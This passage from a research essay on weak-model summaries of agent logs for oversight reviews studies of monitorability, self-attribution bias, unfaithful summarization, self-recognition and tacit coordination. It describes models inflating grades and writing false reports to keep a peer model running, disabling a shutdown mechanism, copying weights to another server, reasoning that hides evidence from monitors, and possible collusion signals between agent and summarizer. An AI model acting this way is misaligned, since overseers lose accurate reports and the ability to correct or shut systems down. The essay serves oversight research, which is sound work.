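These figures are weak evidence of how *w* compares with *c*, the rates at which a weak and an honest capable summarizer keep the decisive evidence. Under the first method, the smaller models preserved 70% and 53% of the agent's success, on either side of the 63% implied by the invented numbers for subtle sabotage. Under the second, they preserved 92% and 98%, close to the invented numbers for plain misconduct. But an agent needs to know which file it was editing and what it has already tried, while an overseer needs to know whether the agent cheated, so a summary could serve one well and the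 other badly. The agent may also work better from notes in its own style, and 25 tasks is a small sample.

Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that good scaffolding can let weaker models reliably monitor stronger agents. Scaffolding is the software that organises how a monitor works through a log.

There may be no direct test partly because omissions are hard to count, since they leave nothing in the summary to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to detect omissions by altering the source. In the bakery case, their method would change "March" to "May" in the log, leave the summary alone and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If it hardly falls, the summary probably doesn't depend on the fact. They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries,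 where one summary in each pair covered a given fact and the other left it out. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Asking another model to find what a summary left out may not work well either. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether 14 models could identify what had been deliberately removed from texts averaging 5,000 tokens. The models found this much harder than spotting something odd inserted into a far longer text. Marking the places where text was missing improved their performance by an average of 35.7%, but a summary has no such marks. Models have improved a good deal since June 2025, so this result may no longer hold for the best of them. Planted cases avoid the problem because the tester already knows which entries the summary has to mention.

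### How readable reasoning narrows the gap

A weak summarizer has a much easier job if the agent explains itself. Suppose that just before entry 288 the agent had written, "I'll train on the history file. It still includes March, so the test will look better than it should." The summarizer would only have to keep that explanation in its summary. It wouldn't have to remember entry 23 or know why including March matters, because the agent would already have made the connection.

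Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what an agent did, or why, from the agent's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, stress that it depends on both models, because the reasoning must contain the relevant information and the monitor must be able to understand it. The agent can leave out anything both models already know. In their example, an agent doing long multiplication doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

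A weaker summarizer has less knowledge in common with the agent. A very capable agent may skip a step that is as easy for it as 2 × 2 = 4, and a weak summarizer may be unable to fill it in. Whether a chain of thought is complete enough to summarize could therefore depend on the summarizer's capability.

Tian and colleagues found that monitors generally caught moderately fewer harmful tasks when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Copying a folder of pictures, for instance, could be a backup or a theft, and the reasoning made clear which. But the monitors that saw the reasoning also saw the user's instruction, which may account for part of the benefit. In rare cases the reasoning made detection worse, probably because the monitor overanalyzed a harmful action and arrived at an innocent explanation.

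Chains of thought may be becoming less helpful to summarizers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

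OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports this decline in ordinary tests, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. Astra did a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol then answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Sol did worse when it read Astra's chain of thought than when it read another copy of Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence. Sometimes Astra wrote almost nothing. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer.

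Astra's wording could also mislead a weaker summarizer. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal code modularization (splitting a program into tidy parts), while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. But a summarizer that relies on the agent's own account would probably report that the agent had reorganized the code. To recognize the workaround, it would need to be able to judge the code for itself.

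Part of the decline may reflect a capability gap, since Astra is more capable than its monitor, while Sol's monitor was also Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's short reasoning and a smaller part to the monitor's errors, but a stronger monitor might have inferred more from the little Astra wrote.

The agent's actions remain in the log, and monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI believes that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough to detect without the agent's reasoning, but it warns that subtler misbehaviour can be hard to tell apart from honest mistakes. In the bakery log, the actions show that the agent trained on March, but only its reasoning could show whether it did so knowingly.

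Some experts are more worried about the models that will follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly, alarmed several of them. They fear that other companies will copy and extend the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

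Developers can cause a similar decline by training models to reason more briefly, which saves money, but they may be able to undo some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, an AI judge's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The researchers then trained the model again, rewarding reasoning that made its final output easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

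## Can a summarizer distort a log without meaning to deceive?

Suppose a summary calls the bakery's March test fair, and the overseer then finds in entry 288 that the agent trained the forecast on March data. The summarizer may have been covering for the agent, or it may not have understood the entry. It could also be biased, meaning that it can understand the entry in one setting but misjudge it in another, without intending to mislead anyone. An overseer can't rule out bias by choosing a trusted model, because trust concerns only intent.

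### How to tell inability, bias and intent apart

Any of the three causes could produce the same bad summary. To tell them apart, the overseer has to change something about the task and see whether the summary changes too.

| Change | Inability | Bias | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the log, but present it as somebody else's work | Same poor summary | Summary may improve | Summary may improve |
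| Announce that a person will compare the summary with the log | Little change | Little change | Less concealment |
| Use material in which there is nothing to hide | Mistakes continue | Distortion continues | No reason to distort |

Keeping the whole log and changing only its apparent author is a better check of the model's ability than showing it entries 23, 61 and 288 on their own and asking whether the test was fair. If the model still sees no problem in the isolated entries, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it explains the problem at once, the result is harder to interpret, because it may still be unable to find those three entries among 400, which is part of the job.

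None of these tests is conclusive, because a deceptive model could pretend to be incapable, and an honest one may take more care if it expects to be checked.

### When a model judges its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges the same action differently when it appears in the model's own turn rather than the user's. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second format, the action appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

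The researchers used ten models and four main datasets:

- **Code correctness.** Models repaired faults in real software projects and rated their repairs. The projects' own tests supplied the right answer.
- **Code risk.** The researchers planted comments that urged unsafe coding practices, kept the cases where a model complied, and asked how risky the code was and whether to approve it.
- **Computer use.** Models rated actions in 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The models had not produced these actions themselves.
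- **Company email.** A model under threat of replacement handled a firm's email and could leak confidential documents.

In the baseline, the model rated a working repair as more correct than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the repair was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model repaired and rated in one reply. Most of the increase in ratings went to failing repairs, which a review is supposed to catch.

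The effect on individual decisions could be much larger. In one code-risk setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch if it appeared to be their own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

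Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect. When the researchers kept the baseline format and attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, a model's average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had produced. It often vanished when the software placed another model's code in their turn, though some remained in the computer-use scenarios. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason made no consistent difference.

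The bias doesn't look like deliberate self-protection. A model that wanted to protect its own work would presumably do so when told the work was its own. The researchers also found a weaker form of the bias in multiple-choice questions, where the models had nothing to hide. Inability doesn't explain it either, since the same models recognised the risk in the baseline. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. They conclude that models that aren't scheming can produce failures that resemble collusion, so such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

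Labels had a larger effect in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and then rated one another's selections. The models didn't write the ingredients, so the judges couldn't recognise a style. Without labels, the judges that could tell good selections from bad did not favour their own, after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness. But telling a judge that a selection was its own, rather than another language model's, raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

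The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Half a point out of ten is 5% of the range, and the shift that Chae and colleagues measured is 5 to 10% of theirs. Both are much smaller than a fall from 9 to 0. The shift in Chae and colleagues' study also concerns a matter of taste, where a judge has little besides the label to base a decision on. Whether an agent respected the spirit of its instructions is partly a matter of taste too, so it may be worth removing the agent's name from a log before summarizing it.

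### Summarizing one's own run

An agent that summarizes its own run is judging its own earlier turns, the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. The final messages in the refund log and the bakery log are summaries of this kind. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it broke any instructions, has the same problem because the agent answers in the same conversation.

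A fresh copy of the same model should largely avoid the bias if it receives the log as a text document in a user turn. The repairs in the baseline were also the model's own work, and it still judged them well. So the overseer needs a new conversation but not necessarily a different model. This takes somewhat more computation, because the software can't reuse what it has already computed for the agent's conversation. If the software instead duplicates that conversation and adds a question at the end, the agent's actions will appear in the copy's own turns, and the bias will probably return.

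Ordinary tests can miss this bias. When a model rated another model's repairs, it was right about 99% of the time in every format. A developer who tests a model on a fixed set of planted cases from other agents might therefore see excellent results, then get much worse ones when the model summarizes its own logs. To measure the bias, the developer has to test the model on summaries of misconduct it committed itself.

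These experiments measured ratings of single actions. A summarizer that gives a leak a risk score of 0 seems likely to leave it out of a summary, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't study runs with many turns, or agents that summarize their own history and continue from the summary. Over many turns, an early omission could carry through to every later summary.

### When the summarizer disagrees with the source

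Starting a new conversation doesn't help if the summarizer objects to what the log contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how models summarize documents they believe are wrong. The researchers built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except for the claim, which the models agreed with in one version and rejected in the other.

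They asked for a one-sentence summary and sorted the results into eight kinds. The examples here are invented, for a document which reports that the Sun orbits the Earth:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same, with a separate note that this contradicts astronomy. |
| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
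| Editorial labelling | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. |
| Reframing | The document is a parody of a scientific study. |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. |
| Silent inversion | A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. |

Only the top two count as faithful. An AI judge sorted the summaries, and on a sample of 100, its judgments of which were faithful always matched those of the majority of five people.

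The researchers tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, from eight families. Every checkpoint was less faithful when summarizing documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. GPT-4o's figures were 99.1% and 78.6%.

The models scored high on documents they agreed with, so they were able to do the task. The distortion also varied with the models' confidence. The gap was close to zero on contested political, historical and scientific questions, where the models had no firm view. It averaged 17 points on plain facts and mathematics and 31 points on health misinformation, false science and social prejudice. When a model reverses a wrong sum in someone else's document, this suggests bias rather than an intent to deceive,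 because the model has no obvious reason to conceal the error.

The gap is more dangerous in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the 386 documents about misinformation and prejudice, and silently inverted the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently inverted the claim in 46.9%. An overseer who gets a refusal knows to open the log, so Claude may be the safer summarizer, even though its overall gap is slightly larger.

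### Where silent override comes from

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, often using direct preference optimization (DPO). Many then reward the model for answers that a program can verify. Zahraei and colleagues followed four models through these stages. The gap was 4 to 12 points after imitation and 11 to 31 points after DPO, and the last stage changed it by less than four points.

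DPO also made the distortion harder to see. In Tulu-3 70B, silent inversions on the misinformation and prejudice documents rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

An experiment by Zahraei and colleagues suggests that safety training plays a smaller role in the problem on these topics than they claim. They call it a primary driver, but when they trained a model without the safety data, its gap on these topics after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so about four-fifths of it remained. They got a better result by rerunning DPO with pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred answer, which halved the overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether this made the model less safe or less capable.

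Asking a model to reason before summarizing widened the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable documents in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 10.3% of the disagreeable documents and 42.4% of the agreeable ones, because it treated both as suspect. In 65% of cases with disagreeable documents, its reasoning called the source untrustworthy and gave that as grounds for not reporting the claim. GPT-4o most often failed by changing the claim without mentioning the change in its reasoning.

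The model hardly ever committed to a faithful summary in its reasoning and then failed to write one. But Claude's reasoning makes it hard to separate bias from intent, because Claude knew it was departing from the document and apparently meant to protect the reader. That motive is very different from protecting an agent, but a summary that doesn't disclose the change still misleads the overseer.

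### Does a trusted model avoid these biases?

A weak trusted model that summarizes another model's log isn't judging its own work, so self-attribution bias should matter little. But a fresh copy of the agent gets most of the same benefit, and weak models don't seem less prone to the bias. Khullar and colleagues note that smaller and open-weight models tend to shift their judgments more. Their one ranking of models, on essays the models hadn't written, doesn't show a clear effect of size. The small Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient towards essays presented as its own, while Gemma 3 27B, also fairly small, was the harshest.

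Silent override at first seems to favour weak models. In all five families that Zahraei and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model had the larger gap. But they also tried adding an instruction to report only what the document states, without any knowledge, opinion or judgment of the model's own. These are the shares of disagreeable documents that the finished models summarized faithfully:

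| Family and sizes | Smaller, plain request | Larger, plain request | Smaller, with instruction | Larger, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B and 70B | 89.9% | 69.6% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| OLMo-3, 7B and 32B | 86.8% | 75.9% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-3, 12B and 27B | 86.7% | 85.0% | 80.1% | 93.5% |
| Tulu-3, 8B and 70B | 73.2% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 78.5% |

The smaller model is ahead in every family with a plain request, but adding the instruction puts the larger one ahead in two families and nearly level in a third family. With the instruction, GPT-4o rose to 96.1% and DeepSeek-V3 to 97.0%, above all eight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 75.5%. One added sentence can therefore remove most of the weak models' advantage, so an overseer who wants to avoid silent override has to test specific models and prompts.

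The instruction made Gemma-3 12B less faithful because it banned the separate notes of disagreement that the model had often added when it reported the claim. Its faithfulness on documents about social prejudice fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. For logs, it might work better to ask for a neutral account of what the log records, with any doubts in a separate section.

Asking for a near-verbatim extract is another option, but its effect also depends on the model. The gap fell to 2.5 points for Llama-3.1 70B but rose to 45.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest gap in the study.

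In the break-even formula, these biases lower *w* and *c*, the rates at which the weak model and an honest capable one keep the decisive evidence, but they don't raise *s*, the rate of deliberate concealment. A model that is biased but not deceptive has no reason to behave better in a test, so planted cases should reveal the bias as long as they resemble real use. If the model will summarize its own runs, the planted cases need to include its own misconduct.

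### From short documents to long logs

A log mostly records what an agent did, and a summarizer is unlikely to have firm views about facts such as which file the agent copied. If the near-zero gap on contested questions carries over to logs, the summarizer should report most entries without this kind of distortion. The risk is greater for entries that seem false, offensive or implausible. A summarizer might refuse to describe hateful messages that an agent drafted, or treat a real break-in as a simulation. Such entries may be rare, but they are often the ones an overseer most needs to read about.

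The distortion may also be milder outside the controlled documents. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Under a plain request, the models were unfaithful to 37 to 46% of the posts, mostly by hedging. The judge found only two silent inversions across 4,592 responses. Reasoning first helped all seven models on these posts, though it did not help most models in the main experiment. Some of the hedging may have been reasonable, since "the poster claims" is a fair way to report an anonymous post. The equivalent hedge in a log summary would be writing that an agent "may have" used March when the log shows that it did.

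The main experiment also couldn't measure omission very well. Each document stated its one central claim in three places, so a one-sentence summary could hardly leave it out, and none of the eight categories covers a summary that omits it. In a log of 400 entries, a summarizer that dislikes or disbelieves entry 288 can leave it out instead of inverting it. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test agents' logs or summaries of several documents at once. Texts of 264 words are also too short to show whether a summarizer gradually adopts the viewpoint of the agent whose reasoning it reads.

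## Would a capable summarizer knowingly cover for another AI?

A summarizer colludes when it recognises misconduct in a log and knowingly keeps it from the overseer. Leaving out an entry because it doesn't believe it is not collusion. In the break-even formula, *s* is how often a summarizer colludes, and it is the number with the least direct evidence. Researchers have caught models misreporting another model's work to keep it running, but the scenarios were staged and the models were grading, not summarizing logs.

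### Three routes to collusion

A capable summarizer might understand that entry 132 in the refund log is a cheat and leave it out anyway, either because it doesn't want the company to shut the agent down or because it shares some aim with the agent. To do this, it only has to understand the misconduct, foresee what an honest summary would lead to, and care more about preventing that than about reporting accurately. It doesn't have to know which model wrote the log or receive any message from the agent.

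A summarizer might instead protect only models like itself. It would then also have to recognise that a similar model wrote the log, either from the style or because the log names the model. Even if it did, it could still report any misconduct in the log.

The third route is a coordination signal, which is anything the agent leaves in a log to tell the summarizer to cover for it. The summarizer has to notice the signal and read it as the agent intended, and both have to be willing to cooperate. If they couldn't agree on a signal beforehand, they also have to arrive at the same one independently. This is the most demanding route, but it would be the hardest to catch, because planted cases wouldn't contain the signal.

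### When an honest report would shut down another model

The best evidence that AI models share a disposition to protect one another comes from the 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They tested eight models from six developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and three open-weight Chinese models (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). Each model played a "critic" at a fictional AI company and either evaluated another AI agent or managed the files that held that agent's weights. If the critic did its job properly, the company would shut the other agent down (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Nobody asked the critic to prevent the shutdown. It learned about the other agent from company files or a stored memory, which described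 their past work together as good, mixed or bad.

Two of the scenarios come close to summarizing. In one, the critic wrote a report on a year of financial data for the other agent and graded the agent from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines called for a C, which meant shutdown. In the other, the critic marked 20 of the agent's answers, and the company would retire the agent if its score was too low. Some critics inflated the results to keep the agent above the threshold.

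The critics' reasoning suggests that at least some of this was deliberate. The researchers gave them a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh scoring accurately against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro made up elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would lift the score above the threshold. It was working backwards from a chosen result, whereas a judge that was only biased would have believed its own marks.

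The researchers measured misreporting against a baseline, so ordinary marking errors shouldn't count. They also varied the critic's history with the other agent and found that critics protected a cooperative agent more, but still protected an uncooperative one to some degree. Some critics marked accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and misreported the scores when they believed nobody was, as one would expect from deliberate concealment.

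In the study's most quoted results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied an agent's weights to another server in up to 97%. These figures don't measure misreporting, so neither is an estimate of *s*. A model could be more or less willing to falsify a report than to disable a shutdown mechanism or copy weights.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected the other agent openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the agent deserved an appeals process. The overseer at least knows to read the log after such a refusal, just as when a model refuses to summarize a document.

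These tasks differ from summarizing the refund log in two important ways. The critic knew that its grade would trigger a shutdown, whereas a summarizer usually isn't told what will happen to the agent, though a capable one could guess. This should make covering up less likely in ordinary summaries. But the critic had to record a false score, which anyone could check against the answers. A summarizer can protect the agent by leaving out one sentence, and may find that easier to justify.

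### Is it loyalty, role-play or something else?

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' argument that the study's results may reflect the experiment's setup, as the models may have recognised the fictional company as a simulation and played along. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he wasn't surprised by the results, since the models learn from human data and "humans are protective by default". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to describing the models in human terms. He thinks it more accurate to say that they are doing weird things which people should try to understand better.

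Google DeepMind had found that earlier reports of models scheming to save themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained nothing of the kind. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. The software was realistic, but the scenarios were still invented, and the team didn't test misreporting this way.

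The researchers make weaker claims about motive than the headlines suggest. Yujin Potter, a co-author, said that by calling the behaviour peer-preservation "we are describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive". The paper lists several possible explanations: role-playing, patterns picked up from training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm, and a genuine wish to preserve the other model. Song says the practical implications are the same whichever explanation is right.

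This seems true for an overseer who has already received a false report, but not for one trying to predict when the next will come. If the models were acting out a story about a threatened colleague, they should rarely write a false report about a log that contains no such story. If instead safety training has taught them to avoid harming anyone, including software, they might soften a summary whenever they expect serious consequences for the agent.

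The second explanation got some support when other researchers repeated the experiments on five of the models. They confirmed that critics protect a peer more if the two have worked well together. Then, in tests on four models, they replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a bad review. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. The behaviour therefore looks more like a general reluctance to get anyone terminated than solidarity among machines, though an overseer loses the evidence in either case.

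The replication also gives reason not to rely on exact percentages. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran the model.

### Can a model recognise its own work?

In 2024 the answer seemed to be no. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea of bank security questions. They had ten models write questions whose answers should help a model identify itself, collected answers from all ten, and asked each model to pick its own answer from two, three or five. No model recognised itself consistently, though some were right over 90% of the time on particular questions, often because an answer had a distinctive opening or format.

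The models seemed to claim the best answer as their own rather than recognize which one they had written. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model with some sense of quality but no idea who wrote each answer would produce this pattern.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thyself?* that newer models did no better. They asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, when random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Some of the failures had little to do with style. For example, GPT-5 once ruled itself out as an author, reasoning that GPT-5 didn't exist yet.

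St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in how they asked models to identify their own writing. They tested up to 21 models on conversation, safety questions, code and summaries. Models generally recognized their own writing better when comparing two texts than when judging one alone. Models also tended to claim good writing as their own, as Davidson and colleagues had found. The difference in ability between the judge and the other model, measured by ratings on a public leaderboard, explained between a quarter and a third of the variation in the judge's accuracy.

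A summarizer usually sees one log at a time, as text that a user supplies. In the test that matches this setup, St. Amand and colleagues estimated that 19 of 23 judges (counting some models twice, with and without reasoning) would still beat chance against an author of equal ability. The margins in this test were generally small, and the researchers didn't test long texts or reasoning traces. A log of 400 entries gives a summarizer far more text to judge from, but much of it is output from tools, which doesn't reflect any author's style.

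A summarizer that is poor at recognizing its own logs could still cover up a lot of misconduct. Consider a hypothetical summarizer that covers for every log it believes a copy of itself wrote, and that is right 60% of the time both about its own logs and about everyone else's. It would cover up 60% of the misconduct in its own logs and 40% in the others, so its mistakes would extend the collusion to agents that have no connection with it. A model that answers "not mine" whenever it is unsure, as several did in the tests by Bai and colleagues, would cover up much less misconduct.

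Training a model to recognise its own writing can make it favour that writing. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to do this and then had them rank answers from many models. After the training that had the largest effect, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, mostly ranked its own answers lower. When GPT-OSS was trained to claim Qwen's writing as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. So a model's favouritism can depend on which text it identifies as its own, even when it is wrong. However, ranking a chatbot's answer higher is very different from hiding a cheat. The self-attribution bias described earlier also had little to do with recognition, since it depended on where the action appeared in the conversation.

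### Can two copies agree without communicating?

Economists call a coordination signal that nobody has arranged a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for people to choose it separately. For example, two friends who lose each other in a town might both go to the fountain. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models problems of this kind that earlier researchers had tried on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often agreed with each other as well as people did or better, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the natural choice depended more on culture. Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models in a mixed group did.

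Much of the agreement, though, may come from similar habits rather than coordination. The models' advantage over people was largest when the instructions just said to pick an answer, and it shrank when the instructions said to coordinate. If two copies of a model default to the same number, they will both choose it whether or not they are trying to match.

*Measuring out-of-context Schelling coordination capabilities in large language models*, an exploratory evaluation by a newcomer to the field, tests whether two copies of a model can deliberately coordinate on an answer. The copies saw the same two options in opposite order and had to choose the same one. To exclude agreement from habit, the author first ran the test without asking them to coordinate, then counted only the pairs of options on which they had disagreed. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, only GPT-4.1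 Nano, probably the smallest, beat chance. With written reasoning, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on pairs of English words and less well, though still above chance, on harder material such as emojis.

The written reasoning helps an overseer because the models spelled out the rule they were using, so anyone reading it could have seen the attempt to coordinate. However, the result is dated, and it excludes the latest OpenAI and Gemini reasoning models because the author could not turn off their reasoning. The author notes that a capable enough model could fail such a test on purpose, but thinks the models tested failed because they lacked the ability. More reasoning doesn't always help. In experiments by Aharon and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B often wrote longer and longer arguments, then made an arbitrary choice such as the first option.

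Models can also coordinate well when they know that they are dealing with a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was the same model and had them play single rounds of standard games without exchanging messages. A score of 0 meant the expected result for players who can't coordinate, and 1 meant the best joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Luna scored only between 0.47 and 0.60 in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating. Every model was told that it was playing a copy, so the experiment can't show how much the information helped.

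Several of the smaller models scored badly when the players had to choose different actions, because two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice. This isn't reassuring for oversight, because an agent and its summarizer already have different jobs and don't need to decide who commits the sabotage and who hides it. Results were also much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents, but Sinishaw and colleagues left both frontier models out of those games because of the cost.

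All these games give the players a short list of options and define success. An agent that wants to signal to its summarizer has to choose a signal from countless possibilities and put it in a log full of other material, without knowing for certain that a copy of itself will read it. Failing such a game is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model can't signal to its summarizer, but passing is only weak evidence that it can.

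### Ability, inclination and concealment

A model can be able to collude and have no wish to, as most accountants are able to falsify accounts. It can also be inclined to protect another model in one setting and never do so when it summarizes a log. And if a summary does lack the evidence, the summarizer may not have understood it. Researchers need to show each of these things separately, and so far they have shown only some of them:

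| Route | Ability | Inclination | Concealment in a log summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | Shown when models grade another model's work | Shown in staged scenarios | Not shown |
| Recognition | Weak, on short texts | Small favouritism in rankings, after special training | Not shown |
| Coordination signal | Shown only for simple games | Not tested | Not shown |

The closest evidence for the last column comes from agents' reports on their own work. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated and checked whether the agents' final reports mentioned the cheating. Claude Opus mentioned it in 90.0% of reports, and in 96.7% when told to expect an auditor. Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 86.7% of reports in both cases. The other models mentioned it in 0 to 20% of reports.

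The experiment measured how often agents kept quiet about another agent's cheating but didn't establish why, so the results don't show widespread collusion outside the Claude family. Across all models, agents that expected an auditor mentioned the cheating 31.0% of the time and the rest 29.0%, a difference that could be chance. Expecting an auditor would probably have made more difference if the agents had been hiding something, so many may have thought that a report on their own task didn't need to cover another agent's. More than half of the agents in the main comparisons also cheated, which gave them another reason to keep quiet. A summarizer that is asked about misconduct and has done nothing wrong might be far more forthcoming. Still, the difference between 90% and 20% is large enough that an overseer should want to know which kind of model is writing the summaries.

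### What a weaker or unrelated summarizer changes

Choosing a weaker summarizer helps least against the kind of cover-up with the most evidence, in which a model protects a peer. A model doesn't have to be very capable to go easy on another AI. In a replication of the peer-preservation experiments with five sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the smaller models tended to protect the peer more, although the trend wasn't steady. A weak model may still be safer because it will probably cover up more clumsily, but its small size isn't evidence that it intends to be honest.

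Using a summarizer from a different developer doesn't clearly help against deliberate cover-ups either, since models from all six developers protected their peers. If the cause is a general reluctance to get anyone terminated, the summarizer's relationship to the agent hardly matters. It would make more sense to give the summarizer no information about what will happen to the agent or about any history the two share.

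A weaker model has a clearer advantage in that it is less likely to recognize text as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models are about each next word as they process a text. Larger models were less uncertain when the text was their own than when another model had written it. The effect was largest at about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about 2 billion. This difference in internal processing doesn't show that a model can act on it. A weak model that judges by quality is also unlikely to mistake a much more capable agent's work for its own.

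A summarizer from another developer can't correctly recognise the agent as a copy of itself, but it could do so mistakenly, because models readily credit GPT and Claude with other models' writing. If the log states the agent's name, the summarizer may not need to recognise the writing. An overseer who wants to keep the summarizer from identifying the agent therefore has to remove such cues as well.

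To guard against coordination signals, using a summarizer from a different developer probably helps more than using a weaker one. Sinishaw and colleagues found that among open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were not clearly better at coordinating, and GPT-4.1 Nano beat much larger models in the test without reasoning. Models from the same family agree more often, and one developer's training could in principle teach an agent and a summarizer the same signal. Mixed groups of models still agree on many focal points, so some risk remains. A summarizer from another developer can also be a capable model, so the overseer still benefits from its better understanding of the log.

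## What have developers and investigators done in practice?

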